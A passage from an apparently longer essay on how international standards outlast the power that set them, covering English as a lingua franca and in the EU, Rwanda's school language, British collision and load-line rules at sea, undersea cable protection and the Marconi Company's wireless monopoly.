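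France did not have to enforce the use of French in diplomacy. Upper-class families all over Europe hired French tutors, foreign ministries expected recruits to know the language, and the precedents negotiators wanted to copy were in French. But the number of users was small, so a few powerful newcomers could upset the arrangement. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, neither Woodrow Wilson nor David Lloyd George could comfortably negotiate in French, while the French premier, Georges Clemenceau, spoke good English. The Treaty of Versailles gave the English and French texts equal authority. The treaty with Austria a few months later still gave the French text priority on most subjects, but the League of Nations worked in both languages. French lost its monopoly even though France hosted the conference as a victor, mainly because the United States had joined the leading powers without the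 habit of using French.

### English and Ostler's forecast

English has never had to survive a shift of world power to a country that speaks another language. The United States already spoke English when it overtook Britain, and its government paid to spread the language further. Phillipson quotes a former director of the Center for Applied Linguistics in Washington, who called the official and foundation money spent on English between 1950 and 1970 "perhaps the most ever spent in history" on propagating a language. Britain's decline is therefore poor evidence that English would survive America's.

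Ostler expects English to shrink as people lose their reasons for learning it. He points to the shores of the Indian Ocean, where English lost ground in the later twentieth century. Phillipson replies that in the countries concerned, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Tanzania, English is still at the top of the language hierarchy, although most people know little of it. Ostler doesn't expect Mandarin, Spanish or any other large language to replace English, because each is too concentrated in its own region. English might survive as a convenience, much as Wimbledon still hosts the tennis championships although the leading players are no longer British. But he thinks it more likely that translation software will remove the need for any lingua franca.

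Others expect English to last, including David Crystal, David Graddol and Robert McCrum, whom Marsh names as Ostler's opponents. The linguist John McWhorter has given the fullest reply. In an extract in Language Log's *McWhorter on the global linguascape of 2115*, he compares English to the QWERTY keyboard, because it got there first and is now so entrenched in print, schools and media that a change would take enormous effort. He adds that adults find Chinese tones and characters very hard to learn. McWhorter also argues, in *English Will Remain the World's Language*, that a new leading power need not spread its own language. The ancient Persians ran their empire in Aramaic, and the Mongols left Chinese in place when they ruled China.

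Those precedents are less reassuring than they look. The East India Company governed in a language already in use, then replaced it after about seventy years. One reader of the Language Log post objected that neither Britain nor the United States adopted French when it became the dominant power, and another that Turkish speakers did spread their language across much of the Near East. McWhorter's argument from the effort of switching is stronger, but it applies mainly to people who already know English, because the next generation has to spend years learning whichever language its schools choose.

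Ostler says that global English remains as vulnerable to decline as other lingua francas because its users do not pass it on to their children. Phillipson's best reply is that English-only schooling in Singapore has made English a common home language there, and that some Indian and African families are moving the same way. A language with native speakers on several continents would survive even if many language schools closed.

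### The European Union after Britain left

English has not had to outlast the power behind it globally, but it faced a small version of that test in the European Union when Britain, by far the largest English-speaking member, left in 2020. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (Bono-Vandorme, 2021), a report for the French parliament, put native English speakers at only about 1.1 per cent of the Union's population after Britain left, nearly all of them in Ireland and Malta. English remained an official language because the rules do not remove a language when the state that registered it leaves.

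Officials draft almost everything in English, as these figures for the original language of documents show:

| Institution | Year | English (%) | French (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 2019 | 85.5 | 3.7 |
| European Commission | 2024 | 92.7 | 1.6 |
| Council | 2018 | 95 | 2 |
| European Parliament | 2016 | 68.6 | 14.4 |
| Diplomatic service | 2019 | 98.7 | 0.9 |

The 2024 row comes from the European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025), which counts pages by source language, and the other rows come from Bono-Vandorme. The Commission's two rows may not measure quite the same thing, so the rise in English is less certain than its continued use. In 2025 English still ranked first and French second.

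The six founding states of the European Communities worked almost entirely in French. Britain joined in 1973, but French stayed ahead of English until the early 1990s, and 34 per cent of the Commission's documents were still originally written in French in 1999. Bono-Vandorme attributes much of the later collapse of French to the northern and eastern countries that joined in the 1990s and 2000s, where few people learned the language. So their arrival did more to displace French than Britain's had.

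The European Public Prosecutor's Office's choice of English is stronger evidence than the drafting figures. The office began work in June 2021 without British or Irish participation, yet its prosecutors voted to make English their only internal working language. English may even have become easier to accept since Britain left, because it no longer favours a large member state, as French or German would. French survives best at the Court of Justice, where, by custom alone, the judges deliberate in it and everyone who works with them has to know it.

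The legal equality of the EU's official languages has not changed which ones its institutions habitually draft in. In February 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the Commission could not limit recruits' second language to English, French or German without showing that the work required it (*The Court of Justice confirms the unlawfulness of two EPSO notices*, 2023).

The Commission also provides early evidence on Ostler's translation forecast. Its translation software handled 19 million pages in 2017 and 890 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026). Marsh doubted that such tools would ever be good enough, but they have improved greatly since then. *Why studying languages still matters* (Ramirez, 2026) describes applications that produce a sentence in the time it takes to blink. Yet officials with unlimited access to machine translation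 still draft in English, perhaps because colleagues who negotiate over a clause need to edit the same text. Most of the growth in machine translation came after 2023, however, and the officials now at work learned their English long before that.

### Rwanda's schools

Belgium, which ruled Rwanda until 1962, left French in use in the country's schools and offices. Many leaders of the movement that took power after the 1994 genocide had grown up in exile in English-speaking Uganda, and they blamed France for backing the previous government. Rwanda broke off relations with France in 2006 and in 2007 joined the East African Community, most of whose members used English. In 2008 the government decreed that English would replace French as the language of teaching, and in 2009 Rwanda joined the Commonwealth.

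Trade with its neighbours and the quarrel with France both gave Rwanda reason to switch to English, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. The switch was a burden mainly for teachers, many of whom barely knew English. In 2011 the government moved the first three years of primary school to Kinyarwanda, the mother tongue of almost all Rwandans, and in 2019 it decided to return them to English. The change was less complete outside schools. French is still an official language, and in 2018 the organisation of French-speaking countries chose a former Rwandan foreign minister as its head.

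This is relegation in Ostler's sense, but only a small minority of Rwandans spoke the language the government displaced. Governments can also reverse such policies. According to a committee record of the French Assemblée nationale, Morocco brought French back into primary teaching after thirty years of moving its schools to Arabic.

### How far a language resembles a technical standard

Languages persist for much the same reasons as the growers' crates. Each person who learns English makes it more useful to other English speakers, and nobody gains by being the first to draft documents in Estonian. Switching languages is also much harder than switching crates, because it takes years of study.

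But each generation has to learn a lingua franca anew. If people work from 18 to 65 and the same number start each year, a country that changes its school language replaces half its workforce in about 24 years without retraining any adults. A lingua franca can therefore fade even if all its existing users keep using it, which is why Phillipson agrees with Ostler that it needs official bodies and schools to survive. People can also know two languages at once, whereas a hydrant takes only one size of hose. This makes a gradual switch possible, as it was for the lawyers in Calcutta, and allows an old language to linger.

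People attach their identity to a language in a way they do not to most technical standards. In 2021 French deputies proposed making French the European Union's only working language, and they would probably not feel as strongly about a paper size. A language also has no single specification. Nobody can amend English the way the Metre Convention's member states redefined the metre, and English speakers in Lagos and London need not agree on what is correct.

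Aviation comes closest to making English a technical standard. ICAO, the agency that sets aviation's units, also prescribes standard phrases for radio calls. Controllers may use their own language, but they must offer English on request at airports and on routes that serve international flights. In 1996 a Kazakh cargo plane and a Saudi airliner collided near Delhi, killing all 349 people aboard, and investigators partly blamed the Kazakh crew's poor English. In 2003 ICAO adopted a six-level proficiency scale, with level four as the minimum for pilots and controllers in international service. An American decline would leave ICAO's members in control of that rule.

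Identity has influenced the choice of language even in air traffic control. Canadian pilots went on strike in 1976 to stop controllers in Quebec from using French, arguing that two languages on one frequency were dangerous. A government inquiry concluded in 1979 that bilingual control was safe, and Quebec's controllers have worked in both languages since.

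## Safety at sea: British collision rules and load lines

Captains whose ships met at night in the 1860s could not talk to each other, so each had to work out from the other ship's lamps what kind of ship it was and which way it was heading. Britain wrote the rules for those lamps, and later limited by law how deeply its merchant ships could load. A captain gains nothing by showing the wrong lamps, but an owner earns more on a voyage by loading too deeply. Britain therefore set both a coordination standard and a costly rule for shipping before it lost its lead in the industry.

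The British-registered fleet kept growing until the mid-1970s, but Britain's share of world shipping declined because other fleets grew much faster.

| Year | British share of world merchant tonnage | State of the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | About half | Britain sets its own load line; 21 countries have revised the collision rules |
| 1914 | About 40% | War stops the first load-line conference |
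| 1930 | About 30% | Governments sign the first load-line convention |
| 1966–1972 | A little over 10% | Governments adopt the present conventions |
| Today | Under 1% | Both conventions are in force |

These figures are the rounded shares of the world's tonnage registered in the United Kingdom. British owners control somewhat more than the last figure, perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of the world's fleet, because many register their ships abroad. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage, and the largest owners are companies based in Greece, China and Japan.

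### The collision rules

Two ships on a collision course usually need to do different things, and each captain has to know which ship does what. Sailing ships once followed a single main rule, under which a ship with the wind on its port (left) side gave way to one with the wind on its starboard (right) side. Steamers can ignore the wind, so from 1840, under a simpler rule, each of two approaching steamers was to turn to starboard, whatever the angle between them. Kemp's doctoral thesis, *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea* (1973), gives a case in which this rule fails. Two ships steaming at 10 and 15 knots would collide in 30 minutes if neither turned, but in 15 minutes if both turned to starboard.

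In 1863 Britain replaced the old rules with a code of 20 articles that it had drawn up with France. A steamer carried a white light at the masthead, visible for five miles, and a green light to starboard and a red one to port, each visible for two miles. A sailing ship carried the coloured lights but not the white one. Steamers kept clear of sailing ships. When two steamers crossed, the one with the other on its starboard side gave way, and its captain could tell from the other ship's lights when this applied. American pilots on the Great Lakes later learned the rule as a rhyme, reprinted in an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute: "If to Starboard Red appear, 'Tis your duty to keep clear."

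English judges had ruled that Parliament could not bind foreign ships on the high seas, and that a foreign owner could not invoke a British shipping statute against a British ship there. The law behind the new code therefore let any foreign government consent to having the rules applied to its ships outside British waters. The Crown could then issue an order applying them, and British courts would treat those ships as British for the purposes of the rules. The London Gazette's *Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea*, an order of November 1863, added the Ottoman Empire, the Papal States and Chile to the countries covered. A government that consented gave up very little, and its shipowners gained equal treatment in the courts of the largest maritime power.

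In April 1864 the US Congress passed collision rules almost identical to Britain's. The British government took this as a sign that the United States was willing to have the British rules apply to its ships, and issued an order extending them to American ships.

*The Scotia*, a U.S. Supreme Court case from the December 1871 term, shows how the code became more than a British law. Around midnight on 8 April 1867 the Scotia, a British steamer bound for New York, met the Berkshire, an American sailing ship bound for Le Havre, in the middle of the Atlantic. The Berkshire showed no coloured lights, only a white one at the bow, about four feet above the deck. The officer on the Scotia saw a white light close to the water and took it for the masthead light of a distant steamer whose coloured lamps were still out of range. By the time he realised his mistake, the Berkshire had turned across his bow.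 He turned away, slowed and reversed his engines, but the ships collided and the Berkshire sank with its cargo.

The Berkshire's owners sued. Their lawyer argued that the American and British rules were each only national law, and that combining them could not produce a law for the open sea. He asked how many nations had to join, who decided which nations counted, and who would inform "the unlettered mariner" when enough had joined. One of the owners, a Mr Sears, had earlier argued the opposite in a British court. He had asked for the protection of a British statute on the ground that America had a similar one, and had lost.

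The court agreed that no single nation could change the law of the sea, but it found that more than thirty commercial states, including almost all those with ships on the Atlantic, had accepted the code by the end of 1864. This common consent made the rules law for those states' ships. The court compared the code with the sea law of ancient Rhodes, which at first applied only to Rhodians. Other maritime nations later adopted it because they thought it wise. The judges never said how many acceptances would have been enough. They had already cleared the Scotia under the older rules, so they did not need this argument to decide the case. Even so, the highest court of a rival sea power had held that the code's force did not come from Britain. By the time of the ruling, some of the states on the court's list, such as Hanover and the Papal States, no longer existed.

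The lawyer also claimed that sailing ships commonly left their coloured lamps unlit when far from shore. If he was right, even this code contained a rule that was a small burden to follow, because lamps take oil and attention and often benefit the other ship. The code also required steamers to slow down in fog, which delayed them. The rest of the code needed little enforcement, since a captain who turned the wrong way put his own ship at risk.

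#### From a British text to a common one

For some years Britain continued to revise the code as its own property. According to *Mr. Bayard to Mr. Phelps*, an 1888 letter from the American Secretary of State to his minister in London, a British commission appointed in 1877 drafted a new version, which Britain sent to the maritime nations. Sixteen approved it, and it took effect in September 1880. Congress did not adopt new international rules until 1885, so American ships remained under an older edition of the supposedly common code for five years.

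In his letter, Bayard invited other countries to a conference in Washington and proposed that each have one vote. He thought the fog signals were inadequate now that steamers were faster and more numerous. He also acknowledged that the conference would need Britain's active help to get other countries to accept its results. According to *Summary of Data on Safety of Life at Sea and Lifesaving*, which Niblack wrote while he directed the International Hydrographic Bureau in Monaco, 21 countries met from October to December 1889. Their revised rules required ships to signal a change of course by whistle, and became law for American ships in 1897. Britain thus lost sole control of the text while it still had about half the world's steamships. The delegates did not set up the permanent maritime commission on their agenda, so there was still no international body responsible for the rules.

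The collision rules were slow to change. After the Titanic sank, a London conference of 1914 asked for several changes, including adding SOS to the list of distress signals. A London conference of 1929 approved a complete revision, but governments did not ratify it. Britain invited the maritime states to London again in 1948 (HMSO, *Final Act of the International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea*, 1954), and this time new collision rules followed. Another conference amended them in 1960, mainly to take account of radar.

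The body now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency based in London, then took over the work. A conference it called in 1972 rewrote the rules as a separate treaty. *Convention on the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, 1972* (1972) required at least 15 states with 65 per cent of the world's tonnage to join before it could take effect, so no single fleet could bring it into force. It took effect in 1977. IMO explains that older conventions usually needed two thirds of their members to accept an amendment, which became harder as more members joined. The 1972 treaty can be changed faster through "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. The treaty now has 164 member states with 98.63 per cent of world tonnage, according to The Nautical Institute's *The IMO*.

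Ships at night still show a white light at the masthead, green to starboard and red to port, and two power-driven ships meeting head-on each turn to starboard. Harley, in *The Collision Regulations 1972*, says the 1863 code set the pattern for the modern rules. No later maritime power seems to have wanted different rules. The United States copied the code within about a year, and any newcomer to the Atlantic trade had to sail among ships that already used it.

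America's inland waters show how an old version of a standard can survive in a closed network. The rules of 1864 applied on American rivers as well as at sea, and Congress left them in force inland when it adopted new rules for the high seas. By 1897 the 1864 rules governed only the Red River of the North and the rivers that flow into the Gulf of Mexico. Other inland waters had separate rules, and inland signals had come to differ from those used at sea. At sea, a ship blew its whistle to signal that it was turning, while on inland waters it did so to propose a side on which to pass, and the other ship had to answer. River pilots mostly met other river pilots, so they had little reason to change. Congress did not pass a single code for inland waters until 1980.

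A conference recommendation does not guarantee agreement on a common standard. The Washington delegates also proposed uniform buoys, but Niblack counted about 26 systems in use in the 1920s. A 1912 conference in St Petersburg had changed the Washington proposals, and three countries had adopted its version. No dominant power had already taught everyone one system. Port authorities also had less reason to agree, because a harbour's buoys do not have to match those of the next harbour, whereas ships need to match each other's lamps. Changing buoys costs the port money, and the benefit goes mainly to visiting ships.

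The IMO cannot punish a ship that breaks the collision rules. Each government enforces them on ships that fly its flag, and coastal states enforce them in their own waters. After an accident, courts or arbitrators, often in London, divide the damages according to who broke which rule. The officers may also lose their certificates or, as Kemp notes, shipowners may no longer want to hire them.

### The load line

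A ship's *freeboard*, the height of its deck above the waterline, keeps waves off the deck and leaves some buoyancy in reserve. Owners can carry more cargo by giving up freeboard. In 1907 the chief officer of one large steamer reported that loading seven inches deeper meant 170 more tons. At a hypothetical rate of £1 a ton, that would earn another £170 per voyage with the same ship and much the same crew.

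The risk fell mainly on the crew. *The Merchant Shipping Act, 1876*, an article published that year in Lifeboat Magazine, complained that only the owner's honour and financial interest guaranteed a ship's seaworthiness, and that over-insurance could cancel or even reverse that interest. An owner with a large enough policy might make money when the ship sank.

Lloyd's Register is a *classification society*, a private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition. In 1835 it recommended three inches of freeboard for each foot of depth in the hold, so a ship with a hold 20 feet deep would keep five feet of its side above water. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What is the Plimsoll line?* says that many owners ignored the rule. Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and Member of Parliament, then campaigned for a legal limit against strong opposition from shipowners.

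#### From "intends" to "lawful"

Popular accounts of the load line laws contain some errors. *Plimsoll draws the line* (Boult, 2026) dates the first statutory load line to the summer of 1876, but a temporary law had already required one from November 1875. Lloyd's Register Foundation says that the 1876 Act made load lines compulsory on foreign ships using British ports, but the Act's text, which The Hongkong Government Gazette reprinted that December, requires them only on British ships.

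The Act also left the position of the line to the owner. He had to paint a disc 12 inches across on each side of the ship, with a horizontal line through it, to show the depth to which he "intends to load the ship for that voyage". The master had to copy the measurement into the crew's contract before anyone signed it, so sailors could at least find out what they were agreeing to. An owner or master who let the centre of the disc go under water faced a fine of up to £100. But an owner who wanted to load deeply could paint the disc higher, and some are said to have put it on the funnel.

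The serious threat in the Act was detention, because a detained ship earned nothing. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for shipping, could hold any ship it thought dangerously overloaded if the ship was British, or if it was foreign and loading in a British port. But officials had to judge each case on its merits, the owner could appeal, and the Board paid compensation if the ship turned out to be safe.

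Fixing the line by law required a formula that would work for every ship. Lloyd's Register drew up tables in 1882, and a government committee adapted them in 1885. The tables set reserve buoyancy at 22 per cent for a 120-foot steamer and 35 per cent for a 408-foot one. The committee of Lloyd's Register used the tables to assign lines to a considerable number of ships before any law required it. In 1890 Parliament made the tables binding. The Hongkong Government Gazette's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1890* prints the old wording beside the new, under which the disc marks the depth to which "it shall be lawful to load the ship".

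British owners now had a limit that their foreign competitors did not. A government only had to be willing to join the collision code, but the law on overloading set a stricter test for foreign rules. Section 445 of the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* (Irish Statute Book) exempted foreign ships from detention and fines in British ports if the Board of Trade certified that their own country's rules on overloading were "equally effective", unless that country refused the same treatment to British ships. The stricter test makes sense for a costly rule, because another government could attract business by setting a looser limit.

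The *Merchant Shipping Act 1906* made the load line a condition of access to the British market. From 1 January 1909, or at most a year later, the British rules would apply to every foreign ship in a British port, except those exempt under section 445 and those that came in for shelter or repairs. Britain was then the world's largest trading nation, so few shipping lines could afford to stay away.

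### Whether Britain lowered its line to match Germany's

Britain let its own ships load deeper in the same year. Germany had no load-line law in the 1890s, and many German ships carried load lines assigned by British societies. In 1900 the German Marine Association ordered owners to report the depth and cargo of every voyage, and in 1903 it published its own tables. An article in Marine Review (1921), an American shipping journal, describes them as in effect the British tables, updated for newer types of ship. They allowed deeper loading mainly for *awning-deck* ships, which had a light extra deck along their whole length and were now built stronger. The gap between the British and German rules was so wide that neither government could have certified the other's as equally effective.

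The Board of Trade called a conference with the classification societies, which submitted revised tables in February 1906. Marine Review says that Britain did this in response to the German rules, and that most British ships could load deeper as a result. It gives an estimate of 1,000,000 tons of extra carrying capacity. In Parliament, the minister Sydney Buxton called that figure "greatly overstated" but offered no other (Hansard, 1911).

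Ships' officers were angry about the change to load lines. In a Lords debate in Hansard (1907), Lord Muskerry quoted the *Shipping Gazette*'s verdict that, having failed to bring the Germans up to the British standard, "we have gone down to their's". He read out letters from officers, one of whom said that the crew now called their ship a submarine. Another reported that the line on his ship, which was more than 16 years old, had moved by 14 inches, although the government had given 12 as the maximum. Muskerry complained that the societies behind the change had close ties to shipowners. The government replied that the subject was for naval architects and that consulting seamen would have been useless.

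Ministers denied that the talks with Germany had caused the change. In Hansard (1908), Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Board of Trade, said that the talks began only after the revision was complete. The revision had grown out of discussions going back to 1899, though the experts had "duly considered" the German rules. In Hansard (1913), Buxton gave better shipbuilding as the main reason for the change.

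These accounts are compatible. The discussions began before Germany had any tables, and even Marine Review accepts that ships had become stronger since 1885. But its article also says that the German tables helped those already pressing for a revision. German competition probably determined when the change came, and perhaps how far it went. Britain relaxed its line partly because of Germany, but did not simply copy the German one.

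Germany also brought its rules closer to Britain's. In 1908 it adopted Britain's conditions for deeper loading, such as stronger hatches and proper covers for openings in the hull. It also began requiring extra freeboard for the North Atlantic in winter, as Britain did, and dropped special allowances for timber ships and small coasting vessels. In November The London Gazette (1908) published an order that accepted the German rules as equally effective, six weeks before the 1906 Act would have applied the British rules to German ships. Dutch ships gained the same exemption in 1910, according to *Recognition of Foreign Deck-line and Load-line Certificates*.

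It is less clear whether the deeper loading caused deaths. In 1912 two ships sank whose freeboard the new tables had reduced. One court of inquiry found that too little freeboard was the main cause, and the other called the new freeboard dangerously small but did not blame it for the loss. A government committee then reviewed seven years of casualties and reported in 1915 that freeboard had sunk neither ship and that the new tables had not caused a considerable increase in losses. It accepted that some ships had become less comfortable because more water came on deck. Some of its evidence came from the classification societies, which had helped to write the 1906 tables. But in Hansard's *Mercantile marine load line*, a later minister said that the ministry had watched the matter since 1915 and saw no reason to change the conclusion.

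### The international line and who enforces it

The same committee also had to prepare Britain for an international conference on load lines. It decided the British rules were too complicated for an international standard and drafted simpler ones, which followed the German practice of listing each ship's summer freeboard instead of its winter one. War broke out before the conference could meet, and governments did not sign a convention until July 1930, in London. Britain had the world's largest fleet when it gave up sole control of the load line, as it had when it gave up sole control of the collision rules. But its share of the world fleet had fallen to about 30 per cent, and it had already had to bargain with Germany over the limit.

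The United States was the country most likely to upset the arrangement. By the early 1920s it had the second-largest fleet, thanks to wartime shipbuilding, and it had no load-line law. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, how deeply an American ship was loaded depended on the master and the needs of the trade, though insurers sometimes insisted on a classification society's line. From 1910 at the latest, however, American ships in British ports had to meet the British rules, because the United States had no rules for the Board of Trade to certify. For nearly twenty years British law was probably the strictest load-line law that many of them faced.

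Congress finally passed a load-line law on 2 March 1929, to take effect in September 1930. The Naval Institute article attributes the law to growing foreign trade, recent disasters and an approaching conference on safety at sea. The best-known of those disasters was the loss of the Vestris, a British liner that left New York overloaded in November 1928 and sank, killing more than 100 people. The ship was subject to British law, but the inspectors who enforced it were across the Atlantic.

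The American law borrowed the British method. It applied to foreign ships leaving American ports, but exempted those whose own countries had equivalent rules and recognised American load lines in return. The penalty for leaving port overloaded was $500, and leaving in defiance of a detention order could bring three months in prison. The law did not cover voyages between American ports, where ships faced no foreign inspection. The government left the details to a committee of shipowners, shipbuilders, insurers and officials, which Marine Review (1931) praised as an example of industry governing itself.

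The present load-line convention, which IMO adopted in 1966, divides the oceans into zones and seasons, and a ship carries a separate mark for each. A ship that leaves Glasgow in winter for Vietnam crosses the winter zone of the Atlantic, the summer zone of the Mediterranean and then tropical waters. The loading officer has to keep the ship within each zone's limit when it enters that zone.

In the growers' example, the pesticide limit failed once the chain had lost more than a fifth of its market share. Britain has lost more than nine tenths of its share of shipping, yet merchant ships on international voyages must still observe load lines, partly because other countries took over penalising overloaded ships. Under the convention, inspectors in any member state's port can check a foreign ship's certificate and marks and stop it from leaving if it is overloaded. In 1982 a group of European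 port authorities agreed to share their inspection results, and other groups of neighbouring authorities have since done the same. An owner can register a ship in a country with few inspectors, but the ship can still be inspected when it loads or unloads in another member state's port.

Insurers and cargo owners also add some pressure, though they had not stopped overloading before 1876. The rule also became easier for each country to accept once its competitors had it. In 1895 British owners lost cargo to foreigners who could load deeper, but owners today face roughly the same limits as their competitors.

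Enforcement now relies mostly on the states where ships are registered and on the classification societies. The societies work out where each ship's load line should go, check the mark on the hull and issue the certificate, usually on behalf of the state of registration. Lloyd's Register still does this work and competes with Chinese, Japanese, Norwegian and American societies, among others. The shipowner chooses the society and pays its fees, much as in 1907, when Muskerry objected to how close the societies were to the owners.

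## Telegraph cables and early radio

Britain's lead in undersea telegraph cables was even larger than its lead in shipping, but most of the rules that telegraph clerks and radio operators worked by came from elsewhere. The Morse alphabet they used was a German revision of an American one, governments met in Paris to agree the law protecting cables, and Germany devised the distress call. A British company tried to set the rule for everyone in radio, but other governments defeated the attempt while the company still led the market.

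### Britain's cables

*The Submarine Telegraphs of the World*, an article from about 1891 reprinted by History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, counts 1,045 undersea cables totalling 120,070 nautical miles. Governments owned 798 of them, but most of these were short. Private companies owned 107,546 miles, or about 90 per cent of the total. The article describes the companies as "nearly all British", but its own figures do not quite support this. The Danish, American and French companies it lists had at least 20,000 miles between them, so British companies and governments can have owned at most about three quarters of the world's cable.

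British firms had got ahead because British factories could make the cable, London investors would pay for it, and the merchant fleet and the empire supplied customers. The largest firm, the Eastern Telegraph Company, had 21,859 miles of cable and ran every line on the sea route from Cornwall to Bombay.

After the 1880s, American, German and French firms competed with the British on the North Atlantic. The Eastern Telegraph Company and its associated companies dominated most other routes until the 1920s, when shortwave radio began to carry messages across the world far more cheaply. Britain's cable and radio companies merged in 1929, partly because the government wanted to keep the cables, which an enemy could not easily overhear. The Depression then cut traffic, and the cable companies nearly went bankrupt in the 1930s.

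The rules for sending telegrams did not depend on who owned the cables. Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 to agree on charges and procedures. Britain took no part at first because private companies ran its telegraphs, but it joined in 1871 after nationalising them. When governments wrote the first radio convention in 1906, they applied ten articles of the union's 1875 treaty to wireless messages. In 1932 they combined the telegraph and radio agreements and gave the union its present name, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

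### Morse code

Samuel Morse and Alfred Vail's American code of the 1840s had dashes of more than one length and pauses inside some letters, such as C, which was two dots, a short gap and a third dot. In 1848 Friedrich Clemens Gerke, who worked on the telegraph line between Hamburg and Cuxhaven, revised the code so that it needed only dots and dashes of one length. The German and Austrian telegraph authorities adopted a version of it in the early 1850s, and the Paris conference of 1865 adopted that version, with small changes, as the code for international telegrams.

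Gerke designed his version for a land line, but it also suited undersea cables. In one early cable receiver, a spot of light moved right for a dot and left for a dash, so a clerk could not have told a long dash from a short one by its direction.

American railways and telegraph companies kept the original Morse code on their land lines well into the twentieth century. Their clerks mostly exchanged messages with one another, so they had little reason to retrain. Radio operators on American ships had to communicate with foreigners, and they switched to the European version around 1912.

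### Protecting cables on the seabed

The cheapest way for a ship to free an anchor caught on a cable is often to break the cable. A government can punish its own crews for this, but until the 1880s no treaty required it to. France called a conference on the problem, and governments signed the Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables in Paris on 14 March 1884. It took effect in 1888 and applies outside territorial waters to cables that land in a member's territory.

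*Submarine Cables*, a guide by NOAA, the US government's ocean agency, describes its main provisions and what became of them. The last column refers to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the general treaty on the oceans adopted in 1982.

| The 1884 rule | In UNCLOS |
|---|---|
| Breaking a cable wilfully or by culpable negligence is an offence | Article 113, which also covers conduct likely to break a cable |
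| An owner who damages another cable while laying or repairing his own pays for the repair | Article 114 |
| A shipowner who gives up an anchor or net to spare a cable can claim its cost from the cable's owner | Article 115 |
| A warship may check the papers of a suspect ship and report it to the state whose flag it flies | Left out |

The third rule is well designed. When a captain gives up an anchor to avoid damaging a cable, the company that benefits pays for the anchor. If the supermarket chain had paid for its growers' sprayers, it would have had far less need to threaten them.

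The convention still bound 36 states in July 2024, according to *1884 Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables*, a record from Singapore's Centre for International Law (CIL). It renews automatically each year, but it has no organisation to revise it or recruit members. The latest new member listed in the Netherlands Treaty Database's *International Convention on the Protection of Submarine Cables, with additional Article* is Algeria, which joined in 1976. Two 1958 conventions included the convention's rules and extended them to telephone and power cables, and UNCLOS, which has about 170 members, took the rules from those two treaties.

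The duty to punish cable-breakers now binds far more states than ever joined the original treaty, but most of them never accepted its boarding rule. Navies had hardly used the power to board ships. NOAA knows of one publicly reported case, in 1959, when the crew of an American warship boarded a Soviet trawler suspected of breaking several cables.

#### Anchors in the Gulf of Finland

Seabed cables carry more than 95 per cent of internet traffic, according to Ahmed's *Toward a BBNJ-Model Implementation Agreement for Submarine Communications Cables Governance and Protection* (2026). Three recent prosecutions, two over cables and one over a gas pipeline, have tested who can punish a crew for damage outside territorial waters.

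On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S, registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and damaged five cables off Finland. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that after the first cable failed, Finnish officials asked the ship about its anchors, and the crew gave false information and sailed on. The officials then got the ship to enter Finnish territorial waters, where they boarded it. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against the captain and two crew members, ruling that the damage was an "incident of navigation". Under UNCLOS, only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may prosecute crew for such incidents.

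An appeal court reversed most of that ruling in August 2026, holding that the offence had taken effect in Finland and was not an incident of navigation. The case went back for trial, but all three men had already left the country (Martin 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). Martin quotes Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law in Finland, who warned after the first ruling that crews with "a flag state that doesn't care" could go on breaking cables without consequences.

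The cargo ship Fitburg dragged its anchor for about 130 kilometres on 31 December 2025 and damaged two telecommunications cables. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court found that the captain and the boatswain must have known, and sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. They must also pay about €1.9 million, according to CircleID's *Finnish Court Jails Two Ship Crew Members for Baltic Sea Cable Damage*. They can still appeal.

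Hong Kong, as the flag state, was handling the third case. It had charged the captain of the Newnew Polar Bear, a container ship on its register, with severing a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in 2023. *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (Mok, 2026) reports that Hong Kong's lawyers said on 18 November 2026 that they would drop the charges.

The boarding power in the 1884 convention would not have helped Finland against the Eagle S, because neither Finland nor the Cook Islands, the ship's flag state, belongs to the convention. Rules protecting cables are hard to enforce, and the treaties left punishment mainly to flag states, many of which have no cables at risk. The load line is easier to enforce because a port inspector can see an overloaded ship before it sails. A dragging anchor is usually noticed only when a cable fails, and the ship may never call at a port of the country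 that lost the cable. If the Finnish rulings stand, coastal states will also be able to punish offenders, though they will still have to catch the crew.

### The Marconi Company's rule

Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor, founded his wireless company in London in 1897, and it soon became the leading supplier of radio to ships. The company forbade its operators to exchange messages with ships or shore stations that used a rival's equipment. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, ran signal stations along the world's shipping routes. It agreed to use only Marconi equipment in them and to ignore ships that used any other equipment.

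The rule turned the network effect against competitors. If a shipowner bought a German set, most stations would not answer it, however well it worked. They refused its messages because of the equipment that sent them, although the messages themselves were no different.

*The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903), written by an American delegate to the conference, describes how the quarrel became diplomatic. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, was sailing home from the United States on a ship with German wireless equipment. The Marconi station near the Isle of Wight exchanged messages with the ship until its operators learned whose equipment was on board, then refused to take more. The earlier exchange shows that the obstacle was not technical. The emperor then called for a conference.

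#### Berlin, 1903

Nine governments sent delegates to Berlin in August 1903. According to the minutes, in ITU's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*, Germany proposed that coast stations accept messages from any ship, whatever its equipment. The German delegate Reinhold Sydow said that this would prevent a monopoly while the technology was still young.

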